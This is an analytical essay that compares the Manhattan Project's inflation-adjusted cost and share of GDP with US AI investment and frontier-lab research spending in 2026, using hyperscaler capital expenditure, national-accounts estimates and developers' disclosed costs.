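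The rest of the gap must come from the choice of index. The Congressional Research Service used the price index for GDP, which multiplied the original dollars by about 10. Brookings multiplied them by 11.4, even though its target year was twelve years earlier. Brookings doesn't name its index on its web page, but it probably wasn't the consumer price index, because consumer prices rose only about ninefold between 1944 and 1996. An index of military prices seems more likely.

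Military price indexes can produce a gap of this kind. Daggett, writing for the Congressional Research Service a year after it compared the Manhattan Project with Apollo, used defense-specific indexes to convert the cost of the Second World War. The $296 billion became $4.1 trillion in fiscal 2011 prices, or 13.9 times as much. Multiplying the Manhattan Project's cost by 13.9 gives about $30 billion. The agency's published figure for the project is $22 billion, and three years of ordinary inflation explain only a small part of the difference.

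| Conversion | Spending converted | Prices of | Result | Multiplier | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | $1.89 billion, to end of 1945 | 1996 | $21.6 billion | 11.4 | Not named |
| Congressional Research Service | $2.2 billion, to end of 1946 | 2008 | $22 billion | 10 | GDP price index |
| Wellerstein | $1.89 billion, to end of 1945 | 2012 | $30.1 billion | 15.9 | Production workers' labor costs |
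| Tunguz | Probably $2 billion | 2025 | $36 billion | 18 | Probably consumer prices |

The GDP index seems the best price index for the Manhattan Project, because defense indexes track the cost of soldiers and weapons, while the project mostly bought buildings, machinery, materials and labor. But no index is reliable over eighty years. Daggett warns that relative prices shift so much over long periods that experts can reach quite different results with equally respectable indexes. Brookings gives its total as $21,570,821,000, but at most the first one or two digits are meaningful.

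### Which figure fits which question

The figure of about $31 billion measures how much the project bought. The consumer-price figure of $39.5 billion expresses the same money in terms of household spending, which is rarely the relevant comparison for a uranium plant. The $49 billion figure is roughly what the same labor would cost at today's pay. Wellerstein's range of $30 to $50 billion "today" includes all three.

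None of these figures is an estimate of what a government would pay to repeat the project now, because nobody would do it the same way. The project gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium, for example, but engineers made them work after the war. A government would now have no reason to build the K-25 or Y-12 enrichment plants, which together took more than half of the money.

Measured as a share of national output, the project's burden on the economy was equivalent to $128 billion today for the peak year and $302 billion for the whole program. The peak-year figure is 9.4 times the one obtained with the GDP deflator, because real output has grown by that factor since 1944. The gap between the two measures widens over longer intervals. In Daggett's figures, the War of 1812 cost $1.6 billion in 2011 prices, about half the price of one modern destroyer, but it took more than 2% of output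 at its peak, the equivalent of over $300 billion a year in the 2010 economy.

The $302 billion covers five years of spending, so a single year of AI investment belongs beside the $128 billion.

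## How much is being invested in AI?

Companies are on course to invest about $1 trillion in AI worldwide in 2026. About $581 billion of that is in the United States, or 1.8% of American GDP, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). News reports more often quote the combined capital expenditure of the biggest hyperscalers, which the companies disclose every quarter. That total is a good guide to how fast spending is growing, but it doesn't measure American AI investment.

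### What the hyperscalers report

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their total since January to over $515 billion. Their forecasts to investors add up to $720–740 billion for the full year.

| Company | Spending in the third quarter, billions | 2026 guidance at the start of the year | Guidance in July | Guidance in October |
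|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 | $200 | $220 | $220 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 | $175–185 | $195–205 | $195–205 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 | $140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 | $170 |
| Meta | $34.9 | $115–135 | $130–145 | $135–145 |
| Total | $210.2 | $640 or more | $720–745 | $720–740 |

The companies don't all define capital expenditure the same way. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes some leased property. 陆 (2026) reported in *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* that Amazon's finance chief put the quarter's spending at $75.9 billion. Using that number lowers the four-company total to $207 billion. Meta's $34.9 billion includes repayments on leases that accountants treat as purchases, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

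The yearly total is still partly a forecast. To meet their guidance, the four companies would have to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third, but the remaining amounts are very uneven. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet has $63–73 billion left to spend. Its largest quarter so far was $51.4 billion. Meta would need to spend $49–59 billion, at least 40% more than in the third quarter. Amazon and Microsoft together have at most about $93 billion left, about 25% less than they spent in the third quarter. Some of these companies will probably miss their forecasts, though the misses may partly cancel out. Microsoft had already forecast more than $50 billion for the third quarter and spent only $45.2 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges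 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. It then cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

For years before 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes each company's spending from its annual reports and adds Oracle. Its 2026 figures are forecasts from the first half of the year.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total, billions |
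|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | $155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | $150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | $226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | $381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | $755 |

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, rose by half in 2024 and by another 69% in 2025, and is now roughly doubling. Oracle's $65 billion and the October guidance of the other four companies add up to about $795 billion for 2026. The table slightly understates the earlier years because Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their 2025 figures include several months of lower spending from 2024. Fitzgerald's total for the four largest companies in 2024 works out at about $250 billion, compared with $219 billion here.

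Higher prices account for part of the latest increase. Microsoft originally planned to spend $190 billion in 2026, but about $25 billion of that (13%) was due to higher component prices rather than extra equipment, according to Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*.

### Guidance and forecasts for 2027

The five companies have said they will spend more in 2027, but none had given a formal figure by June, according to Wachter and Wachter. In October statements quoted by Fitzgerald, Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected its capital expenditure to "increase significantly". Microsoft has committed to spend more in its fiscal year to June 2027.

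The numbers in circulation therefore come from analysts, and they cover different groups of companies:

- Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four largest, about 37% more than their 2026 guidance.
- Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for five companies, 44% above their 2026 figure. They built this up company by company from contracts and other disclosures. Amazon's share, for example, rests partly on its commitments to supply computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic.
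- The bank Morgan Stanley expects cloud spending of $1.2 trillion worldwide, according to a September headline from Yicai, 陆's outlet.
- The research firm TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That is about 60% above its 2026 estimate of $957 billion. It had previously expected growth of 50%.

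The growth rates are easier to compare than the totals, but they range from 37% to 60%. Further growth depends a good deal on whether the companies can keep raising the money. Rijo reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter equalled 121% of the cash its business brought in. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) fell by 70% to $62 billion.

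Companies can cut some of this spending quickly if demand weakens. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that about two-thirds of its capital expenditure went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said this equipment has fairly short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases. Alphabet seems to have less room to cut. At the end of September it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Those commitments run over several years and include energy and inventory, so they are not a forecast for 2027.

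### Why the total isn't American AI investment

Some of the money is not for AI. Amazon's $220 billion plan includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud unit accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, and that unit also serves customers who run ordinary websites and databases.

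The growth in hyperscaler spending is easier to attribute to AI than the total is. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) increased its net purchases of property and equipment by $94.8 billion, to about $211 billion, and attributed the increase primarily to AI. That doesn't show how much of the other $116 billion was also for AI. Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), write in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the trend in overall hyperscaler spending clearly reflects the AI boom but that the level is hard to interpret.

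The totals also include spending outside the United States. Microsoft opened 31 data centers on five continents between April and June. Epoch AI uses a rough figure of 70% for the American share of hyperscaler spending, so well over $200 billion of the 2026 total would be spent abroad.

However, the total leaves out many companies that are building for AI. Wachter and Wachter count about $38 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 by Elon Musk's AI company xAI and four smaller firms that own data centers and rent out computing power: CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda. Including this spending would add 10% to their five-company total for the year. It wouldn't double-count anything, because a hyperscaler that buys computing from CoreWeave records the bill as a running cost rather than capital expenditure. The total also excludes Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and the chips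 that some of Oracle's customers supply for use in its data centers.

A subtler problem is that Microsoft's capital expenditure includes some leases but not others. It includes finance leases, which, roughly speaking, cover most of a building's useful life and are treated as purchases on credit. It leaves out operating leases, which are shorter and treated as ordinary rent. In July Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's expected life instead of all of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as rent. This change alone cut the company's guidance for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. Hood told investors that its investment plans had not otherwise changed.

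Leases are also becoming more important. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion by March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Meta owns only 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet is renting computing capacity from other cloud companies because it can't build enough of its own. Soto and colleagues warn that, as leasing grows, the published totals could increasingly understate what is being built.

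### Three estimates of the share of GDP

Goldman Sachs started from the companies' reports and tried to correct each of these faults. When it published in August, analysts' forecasts for the American hyperscalers added up to $794 billion for 2026, which suggests it counted the same five companies as Wachter and Wachter. It subtracted the hyperscalers' 2022 spending from this total because its stock analysts believe nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. It then added spending by other AI-related companies in the United States and abroad. For private companies, it relied on press reports and counted all capital expenditure as AI. For foreign companies and those less closely tied to AI, it counted only spending above the 2022 level. It removed finance leases where it could, since the company that owns the equipment may already have counted it.

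To estimate the American share, Goldman Sachs used the locations of announced projects, mostly those of the hyperscalers, and assumed that most other companies follow a similar pattern. It counted all investment by major Chinese and Korean companies as outside the United States. It estimated total investment at $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The usual headline figure of $794 billion therefore understates worldwide investment and overstates American investment by about $200 billion each.

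Goldman Sachs got almost the same answer with two other methods. One measured how far the gross profits of public companies exposed to the AI buildout exceeded what analysts had projected in 2022. The other used official investment figures for the United States and trade data for the rest of the world. The agreement supports the general size of the estimate, but it is weaker evidence that all of the money is for AI, because each method in some way treats growth beyond an earlier level or projection as AI spending. If the companies would have expanded their warehouses and ordinary cloud services anyway, all three methods would count some of that expansion as AI. They also leave out the AI spending that already existed in 2022, which makes the estimates too low.

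Epoch AI starts from the national accounts, the official statistics from which GDP is calculated. These cover investment inside the United States whether the owner is a hyperscaler, a private company or a foreign one. They also avoid most of the trouble with leases, because statisticians record a new building or server once, however its owner and its user divide the payments. Epoch AI adds up three things:

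- Spending on computers and related equipment above its earlier trend. Epoch AI projects the 2015–2022 trend in this spending as a share of GDP and attributes everything above the line to AI.
- Spending on data center construction, which the Census Bureau publishes separately.
- Spending on networking equipment, which Epoch AI has to estimate because the official category includes ordinary telecom gear.

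The networking estimate is the least direct of the three. Arista, a maker of network switches, had 19% of the world market for one common type of data center switch in late 2025. Epoch AI used Arista's revenue to infer a world market of about $36 billion a year, assigned 70% of it to the United States, and added another type of switch sold by Nvidia. The US share of the first market, which is the main part of the estimate, comes to $25 billion. That is less than 0.1% of GDP, so even a large error would hardly change the result.

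The trend line for computers matters more. The official category includes office machines, and Epoch AI points out that the error could go either way, because ordinary computer purchases may have grown faster than their old trend, or companies may have cut them back to pay for AI. But the increase since 2023 closely follows imports of AI processors and Nvidia's sales to American customers, so AI is probably the cause of most of it. Soto and colleagues think this kind of estimate may become less reliable over time, as other changes in the economy make the old trend a worse guide to what would have happened without AI.

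By this method, Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The AI boom had doubled the share from 0.7%.

Wachter and Wachter make a much simpler calculation. They divide the five companies' forecast spending of $755 billion by a projected American GDP of about $31.5 trillion and get 2.4%, up from 0.6% in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025. They acknowledge that the ratio is approximate because it compares worldwide spending with one country's output. They also don't subtract the ordinary spending that the companies were already doing in 2022. Their paper uses the surge in investment to work out how much companies must expect AI's productivity to grow. The imprecision matters little for that purpose because the surge is much larger than the measurement errors.

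The choice of estimate matters more when Wachter and Wachter compare the AI boom with earlier ones. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and they conclude that AI investment will pass this "by a wide margin" in 2026. At Goldman Sachs' figure of 1.8%, AI investment still passes that peak, but by a fairly small margin.

### Why they differ, and which one fits

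A few adjustments explain most of the gap between 2.4% and 1.8%. The calculation below only approximates Goldman Sachs's because it uses a GDP of $32 trillion throughout, Epoch AI's rough figure of 70% for the American share, and the 2022 spending from Wachter and Wachter.

| Step | Billions | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies worldwide, as forecast in June | $755 | 2.4% |
| The same, as analysts forecast it in August | $794 | 2.5% |
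| After subtracting the 2022 level of $155 billion | $639 | 2.0% |
| American portion only, at 70% | $447 | 1.4% |
| After adding other companies' AI investment in the United States (Goldman Sachs' total) | $581 | 1.8% |

Removing ordinary spending and foreign sites takes away almost half of the August figure. Other companies then add back about $134 billion. (The 1.4% in the fourth row matches Epoch AI's result only by coincidence, since it covers five companies for a full year.)

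Goldman Sachs' and Epoch AI's estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest hyperscalers spent about $133 billion in the first quarter, $172 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third. If they meet their guidance, they will spend an average of about $183 billion a quarter this year, 37% more than in the first quarter. Raising Epoch AI's 1.4% by the same proportion gives 1.9% for the whole year, close to Goldman Sachs' 1.8%. The same method gives a little over 2% for the third quarter. These estimates are rough because companies don't always pay for equipment in the quarter when statisticians record it, and because the hyperscalers' worldwide spending may not grow at the same rate as American investment.

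A comparison with the Manhattan Project should measure spending within a country against that country's GDP. The project spent nearly all its money in the United States, so its share of American GDP meets this standard, as do the figures from Goldman Sachs and Epoch AI. The 2.4% figure does not, because it includes data centers in Europe and Asia. Goldman Sachs also gives a worldwide share of 0.9%, which compares spending and GDP for the same area but measures the burden on the world economy.

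Goldman Sachs' 1.8% is the best single figure for 2026, since it covers the full year and two other methods support it. It is a forecast, but the hyperscalers' guidance has barely changed since August. Epoch AI's 1.4% is a sensible lower figure because it measures spending that had already happened. Goldman Sachs expects 2.5% of American GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. It notes that investment in earlier technologies of similarly wide use peaked at between 2% and 5% of GDP.

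All these shares exclude running costs, such as salaries at frontier AI developers, whereas the Manhattan Project's cost included running costs. Goldman Sachs estimates, by averaging the results of its methods, that AI investment since 2022 will total $1.8 trillion worldwide by the end of 2026, so more than half of it falls in a single year.

### Imported equipment

AI investment as a share of GDP counts spending on goods made abroad, including many of the servers. When a company imports $30 billion of servers, investment rises by $30 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. AI investment can therefore equal 1.8% of GDP without making up 1.8% of what the country produces.

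Soto and colleagues tried to measure the effect of AI investment on growth by combining investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade in computers and parts. From 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, these categories added noticeably to growth, but the amount varied widely from quarter to quarter. When imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment. The calculation depends on strong assumptions about which categories to include and how much of the equipment is imported.

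Imports could reduce the demand on American resources a good deal, since computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs. If all the hardware came from abroad, only the remaining third, about 0.6% of GDP, would directly use American labor, land and materials. The true figure is higher because American companies design many of the chips and some of the equipment is made in the United States. Buyers still pay the full price of imported hardware. The Manhattan Project bought most of its labor, machinery and materials at home, so a given share of GDP probably took more from the country's own workers and factories in 1944 than it does now.

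## How much of the money goes into developing more capable AI?

Developing more capable models will take roughly 0.2% to 0.6% of American GDP in 2026, compared with 1.8% for AI investment as a whole. Most of the computing hardware does other work, such as answering customers' requests or choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The Manhattan Project had no customers, so all its spending served one goal, but an estimate for AI has to separate research from the other work done on the same chips.

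### What the developers spend

The best figures are OpenAI's. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published numbers from the company's audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified:

| OpenAI's costs, billions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.8 | $19.2 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly serving customers) | $2.7 | $7.5 |
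| Sales and marketing | $1.1 | $5.7 |
| General and administrative | $0.9 | $1.6 |
| Total | $12.5 | $34.0 |

Research and development cost $19.2 billion in 2025, which was 56% of the total and about 0.06% of American GDP. Microsoft received $10.6 billion of that, which Zitron thinks most likely paid for training models. The other $8.6 billion would cover researchers' pay and any computing from other suppliers.

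OpenAI paid Microsoft a total of $17.2 billion that year, so research made up 62% of the bill. Epoch AI gives a lower share, estimating that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after using more than half for research in 2024.

No accounts for 2026 are out yet, but OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing this year, roughly triple the 2025 amount. If half of that goes to research and other research costs stay at $8.6 billion, research spending will total about $34 billion. A cruder estimate, based on revenue and cash use, is $46 billion. OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion this year (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026) and is on track to use up another $45 billion of cash (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). That implies total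 spending of about $81 billion, and the estimate assumes 56% of it goes to research. It is rough because cash spending can include equipment and leaves out pay in shares.

Anthropic's computing bill has grown even faster. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about $29 billion.

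That computing bill covers both research and serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's own projections, in which $4.1 billion went to training and $2.7 billion to serving customers, giving research a 60% share. That share has probably fallen since. In those projections, serving customers cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at the old rate serving customers would have cost more than the whole computing bill that quarter. It must have become cheaper relative to revenue, but probably not by enough to keep it at 40% of the bill. A third to a half for research seems a more reasonable guess, or $10–14 billion for the year.

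High prices also raise spending on computing. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company told investors that such computing currently costs significantly more than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its total operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The roughly $7.5 billion not spent on computing included $2 billion to match employees' donations to charity, which is unrelated to research.

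The other large American developers belong to bigger companies, whose accounts mix their costs with much else. Computing capacity gives some idea of their size. Epoch AI measures it in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would have the same computing power:

| Developer | Capacity in December 2025, millions of H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
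| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working AI capacity at that date at about 16 million, or 12 million if new chips take six months rather than three to go into service. The five developers therefore had between 38% and 51% of that capacity. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing, but perhaps half of that goes to their frontier laboratories. Google rents much of its computing to other companies, and Meta uses many of its chips to pick the posts and advertisements in people's feeds.

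### Why the cost of a training run is too narrow

News stories about the cost of developing AI often give the price of training one model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate it like this:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Operations are the individual arithmetic steps in the training run, and utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

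The largest known training run in a summary by Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 25% utilization, the run would need about 560 million chip-hours, or 200,000 chips working for almost four months. At $2.25 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.3 billion. Denain and Wu's full ranges of 15–35% for utilization and $1.50–3.00 for the hourly price give a cost of $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. They chose a low utilization range because the Chinese companies they studied use a chip with slower memory and connections, so the true cost of Grok 4 is probably in the lower part of that cost range.

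Even $1.3 billion is only 0.004% of American GDP. But developers spend far more on experiments, on generating training data and on models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the final runs behind released models with all the computing that three companies bought for research:

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
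| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 23% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their research computing when they went public. Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can see what already works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about this because they have only three companies and wide error margins. Their main result is better supported, since final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three companies.

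A comparison with the Manhattan Project should include spending on AI experiments as well as final training runs, because the project's two billion dollars covers more than the methods that worked best. It includes heavy water plants that turned out to be unnecessary and a uranium process that the Army largely shut down in 1946.

### From the price of a data center to a year of research

A data center costs much more to build than a year of the research done in it, because the equipment lasts several years and research uses only part of it. In Epoch AI's cost model, a typical one-gigawatt site costs $44 billion to build and about $8.5 billion a year to own and run.

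A developer that rents computing capacity pays more than the owner's cost, since the owner wants a profit. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If the growth was steady, capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts and OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt, roughly 50% more than the modelled cost of ownership. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's chips were a mix of ages and the two power figures may not cover the same equipment.

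With half of the capacity used for research, research costs about $6.5 billion a year per gigawatt if the developer rents the site, or a little over $4 billion if it owns the site. Each year's research therefore equals 10–15% of the $44 billion in capital expenditure. The rest of the purchase price pays for later years and for serving customers.

### Counting the same chips twice

AI developers rent chips that are already included in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Adding OpenAI's $17.2 billion for 2025 to Microsoft's capital expenditure would therefore count many of the same chips twice.

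The overlap in any one year is smaller than the rent, because part of the rent covers electricity, staff and Microsoft's profit, and part pays for chips bought in earlier years. Over a chip's life, though, the customer's rent must cover its full purchase price for the owner to make money.

The overlap can't always be subtracted, because suppliers rarely list what each developer pays. Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of bigger totals, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did disclose the terms of a smaller deal, under which Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two clusters of data centers. That is $15 billion a year in Anthropic's costs for using machines that xAI had already bought.

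It is safest to count each machine only once, either as capital expenditure or as what developers pay for computing. Researchers' salaries belong in the estimate either way.

Anthropic and OpenAI will use much of their new computing capacity to serve customers, so the very large contracts in the news cover more than the development of more capable AI. By November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, and it expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's July plan allocated $856 billion to computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. Stan notes that OpenAI's partners are financing much of the construction, so the same data centers will also appear in the partners' capital expenditure.

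### Does the plant belong in the count?

Some would say that only AI research spending is comparable with spending on the bomb. The Manhattan Project spent its money to create something that did not exist, and the AI equivalent is developing better models. A chip used to draft a customer's email isn't part of that effort, and it brings in revenue, which the project's reactors at Hanford did not.

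The opposing view is that the full cost of building data centers should count, because the Manhattan Project's total includes the full cost of its plant. Plant made up 73% of that total, and the Army counted the cost of its factories as it built them rather than spreading it over their useful lives. Comparing the total with only the yearly cost of renting computing power for AI research would include the Army's factories but leave out the cost of building the data centers. Developers can also move chips from one use to another, so a data center that now serves paying customers could later be used for research.

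Companies do move chips between AI development and other uses. Meta split its AI chips about evenly between frontier AI and its feeds in mid-2025, by outside estimates, then gave frontier AI a much higher priority later that year. SpaceX went the other way and rented an entire data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google also run the developers' models for their own cloud customers, and the developers may be unable to shift that capacity to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Counting the capacity Microsoft uses this way could add about 25% to OpenAI's computing total. A developer that took chips away from serving its own customers would also lose revenue that helps pay for research.

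If the bomb's factories count in full in the year the Army paid for them, so should the machines that developers use for research. The case for counting chips that could do research but don't is weaker. American steel mills could have supplied Oak Ridge with far more steel in 1944, but nobody counts the steel industry as part of the cost of the bomb. The fairest high estimate therefore counts the full price of new plant, but only for the share used for research.

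### A low and a high estimate for 2026

The low estimate is based on what developers pay for a year of computing. OpenAI's research share is $25 billion, and a third of Anthropic's bill is about $10 billion. The figure for the other three developers is extrapolated from OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2025, which was about $8 billion if half of its cloud bill went to research. Together the three had 1.8 times OpenAI's capacity, which suggests $15 billion, and doubling that in line with hyperscaler spending gives $29 billion for 2026. The total for all five is $64 billion. Some of these machines are abroad, so the estimate includes only 70% of that total, which is Epoch AI's rough figure for the American share of hyperscaler spending.

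The high estimate starts from Goldman Sachs' figure of $581 billion for AI investment in the United States. If the five developers account for half of that, which is near the top of their range in 2025, and half of their share is for research, the result is $145 billion of new plant.

Both estimates add salaries and other research costs, based on the $8.6 billion that OpenAI spent on these in 2025. The low estimate assumes that the other four developers together spent as much as OpenAI, and the high estimate assumes that each of them did.

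| | Low estimate, billions | High estimate, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for research | $64 (yearly cost) | $145 (new plant at full price) |
| Less machines outside the United States | −$19 | Already left out |
| Salaries and other research costs | $17 | $43 |
| Total | $62 | $188 |
| Share of a GDP of $32 trillion | 0.2% | 0.6% |

On present evidence, $62 billion (0.2% of GDP) is a reasonable low estimate and $188 billion (0.6%) a reasonable high one, but the true figure could fall outside this range. It could be higher because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing capacity faster than the rest of the industry, so the five developers may be getting more than half of the new American capacity. If they got 60% of it and used 60% of that for research, the total would be about 0.8% of GDP. The true figure could also be lower than the low estimate, since Google and Meta mostly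 own their chips and don't pay a supplier's profit on them.

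## How many Manhattan Projects does AI investment amount to?

American investment in AI in 2026 is about four times the Manhattan Project's spending in its most expensive year as a share of the economy, and more than forty times in constant dollars. Spending just to develop more capable models is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the project's peak as a share of the economy.

The table below uses Goldman Sachs' forecast of $581 billion for American AI investment in 2026, except where a row gives another estimate. It converts the bomb's cost to 2025 prices with the GDP deflator and assumes a GDP of $32 trillion for 2026.

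| Measure | Manhattan Project | AI | AI as a multiple of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's whole cost and one year of AI investment, constant dollars | $31.1 billion | $581 billion | 19 |
| Costliest year, constant dollars | $13.6 billion | $581 billion | 43 |
| Peak-year share of GDP, low estimate | 0.42% | 1.4% | 3.3 |
| Peak-year share of GDP, middle estimate | 0.42% | 1.8% | 4.3 |
| Peak-year share of GDP, high estimate | 0.42% | 2.4% | 5.7 |
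| Cumulative share of GDP, AI from 2023 to 2026 | 0.99% | 3.4–4.2% | 3.4–4.2 |
| Research only, costliest year, constant dollars | $13.6 billion | $62–188 billion | 5–14 |
| Research only, peak-year share of GDP | 0.42% | 0.2–0.6% | 0.5–1.4 |
| Domestically produced part only, peak-year share of GDP | 0.42% | 0.3–0.45% | 0.8–1.1 |

### Constant dollars

At $581 billion a year, companies invest about $1.6 billion a day in AI in the United States. They pass the whole cost of the Manhattan Project in 20 days. Converting the project's cost with consumer prices makes it 25 days, and converting it with wages makes it a month. (The AI figure is in 2026 prices, so these comparisons are off by a few percent.)

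The ratio is well supported but is a poor guide to effort. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had capital expenditure of $31 billion a decade ago, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). That was roughly one Manhattan Project a year, spent on warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. American defense spending in 1944 was about $90 billion, or $1.3 trillion in 2025 dollars. This year's AI investment is more than two-fifths of that, but it takes less than 2% of national output, whereas the war took 40%.

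### Shares of output

The three peak-year estimates put AI investment at roughly three to six times the Manhattan Project. The highest, 5.7, is based on dividing five companies' worldwide spending by American GDP, so it is best read as an upper bound.

The low estimate, Epoch AI's 1.4% for the first quarter of 2026, is less strict than it looks because it includes ordinary computing that companies were already buying before the boom. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), also from Epoch AI, separates AI from other computing and puts the AI part at about 0.8% of GDP that quarter, out of about 1.5% for all computing infrastructure. The AI part is 1.9 times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

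Spending has risen a lot since then. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, also counts only spending above the 2015–2022 trend, and gets 1.3% of GDP for the third quarter, on track for 1.6% by the end of the year. Those shares are 3.1 and 3.8 times the Manhattan Project's. He puts the whole buildout at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, which is six times the Manhattan Project's share, but nearly half of that would have been spent on the old trend. For AI alone over the full year, three or four times seems the best estimate.

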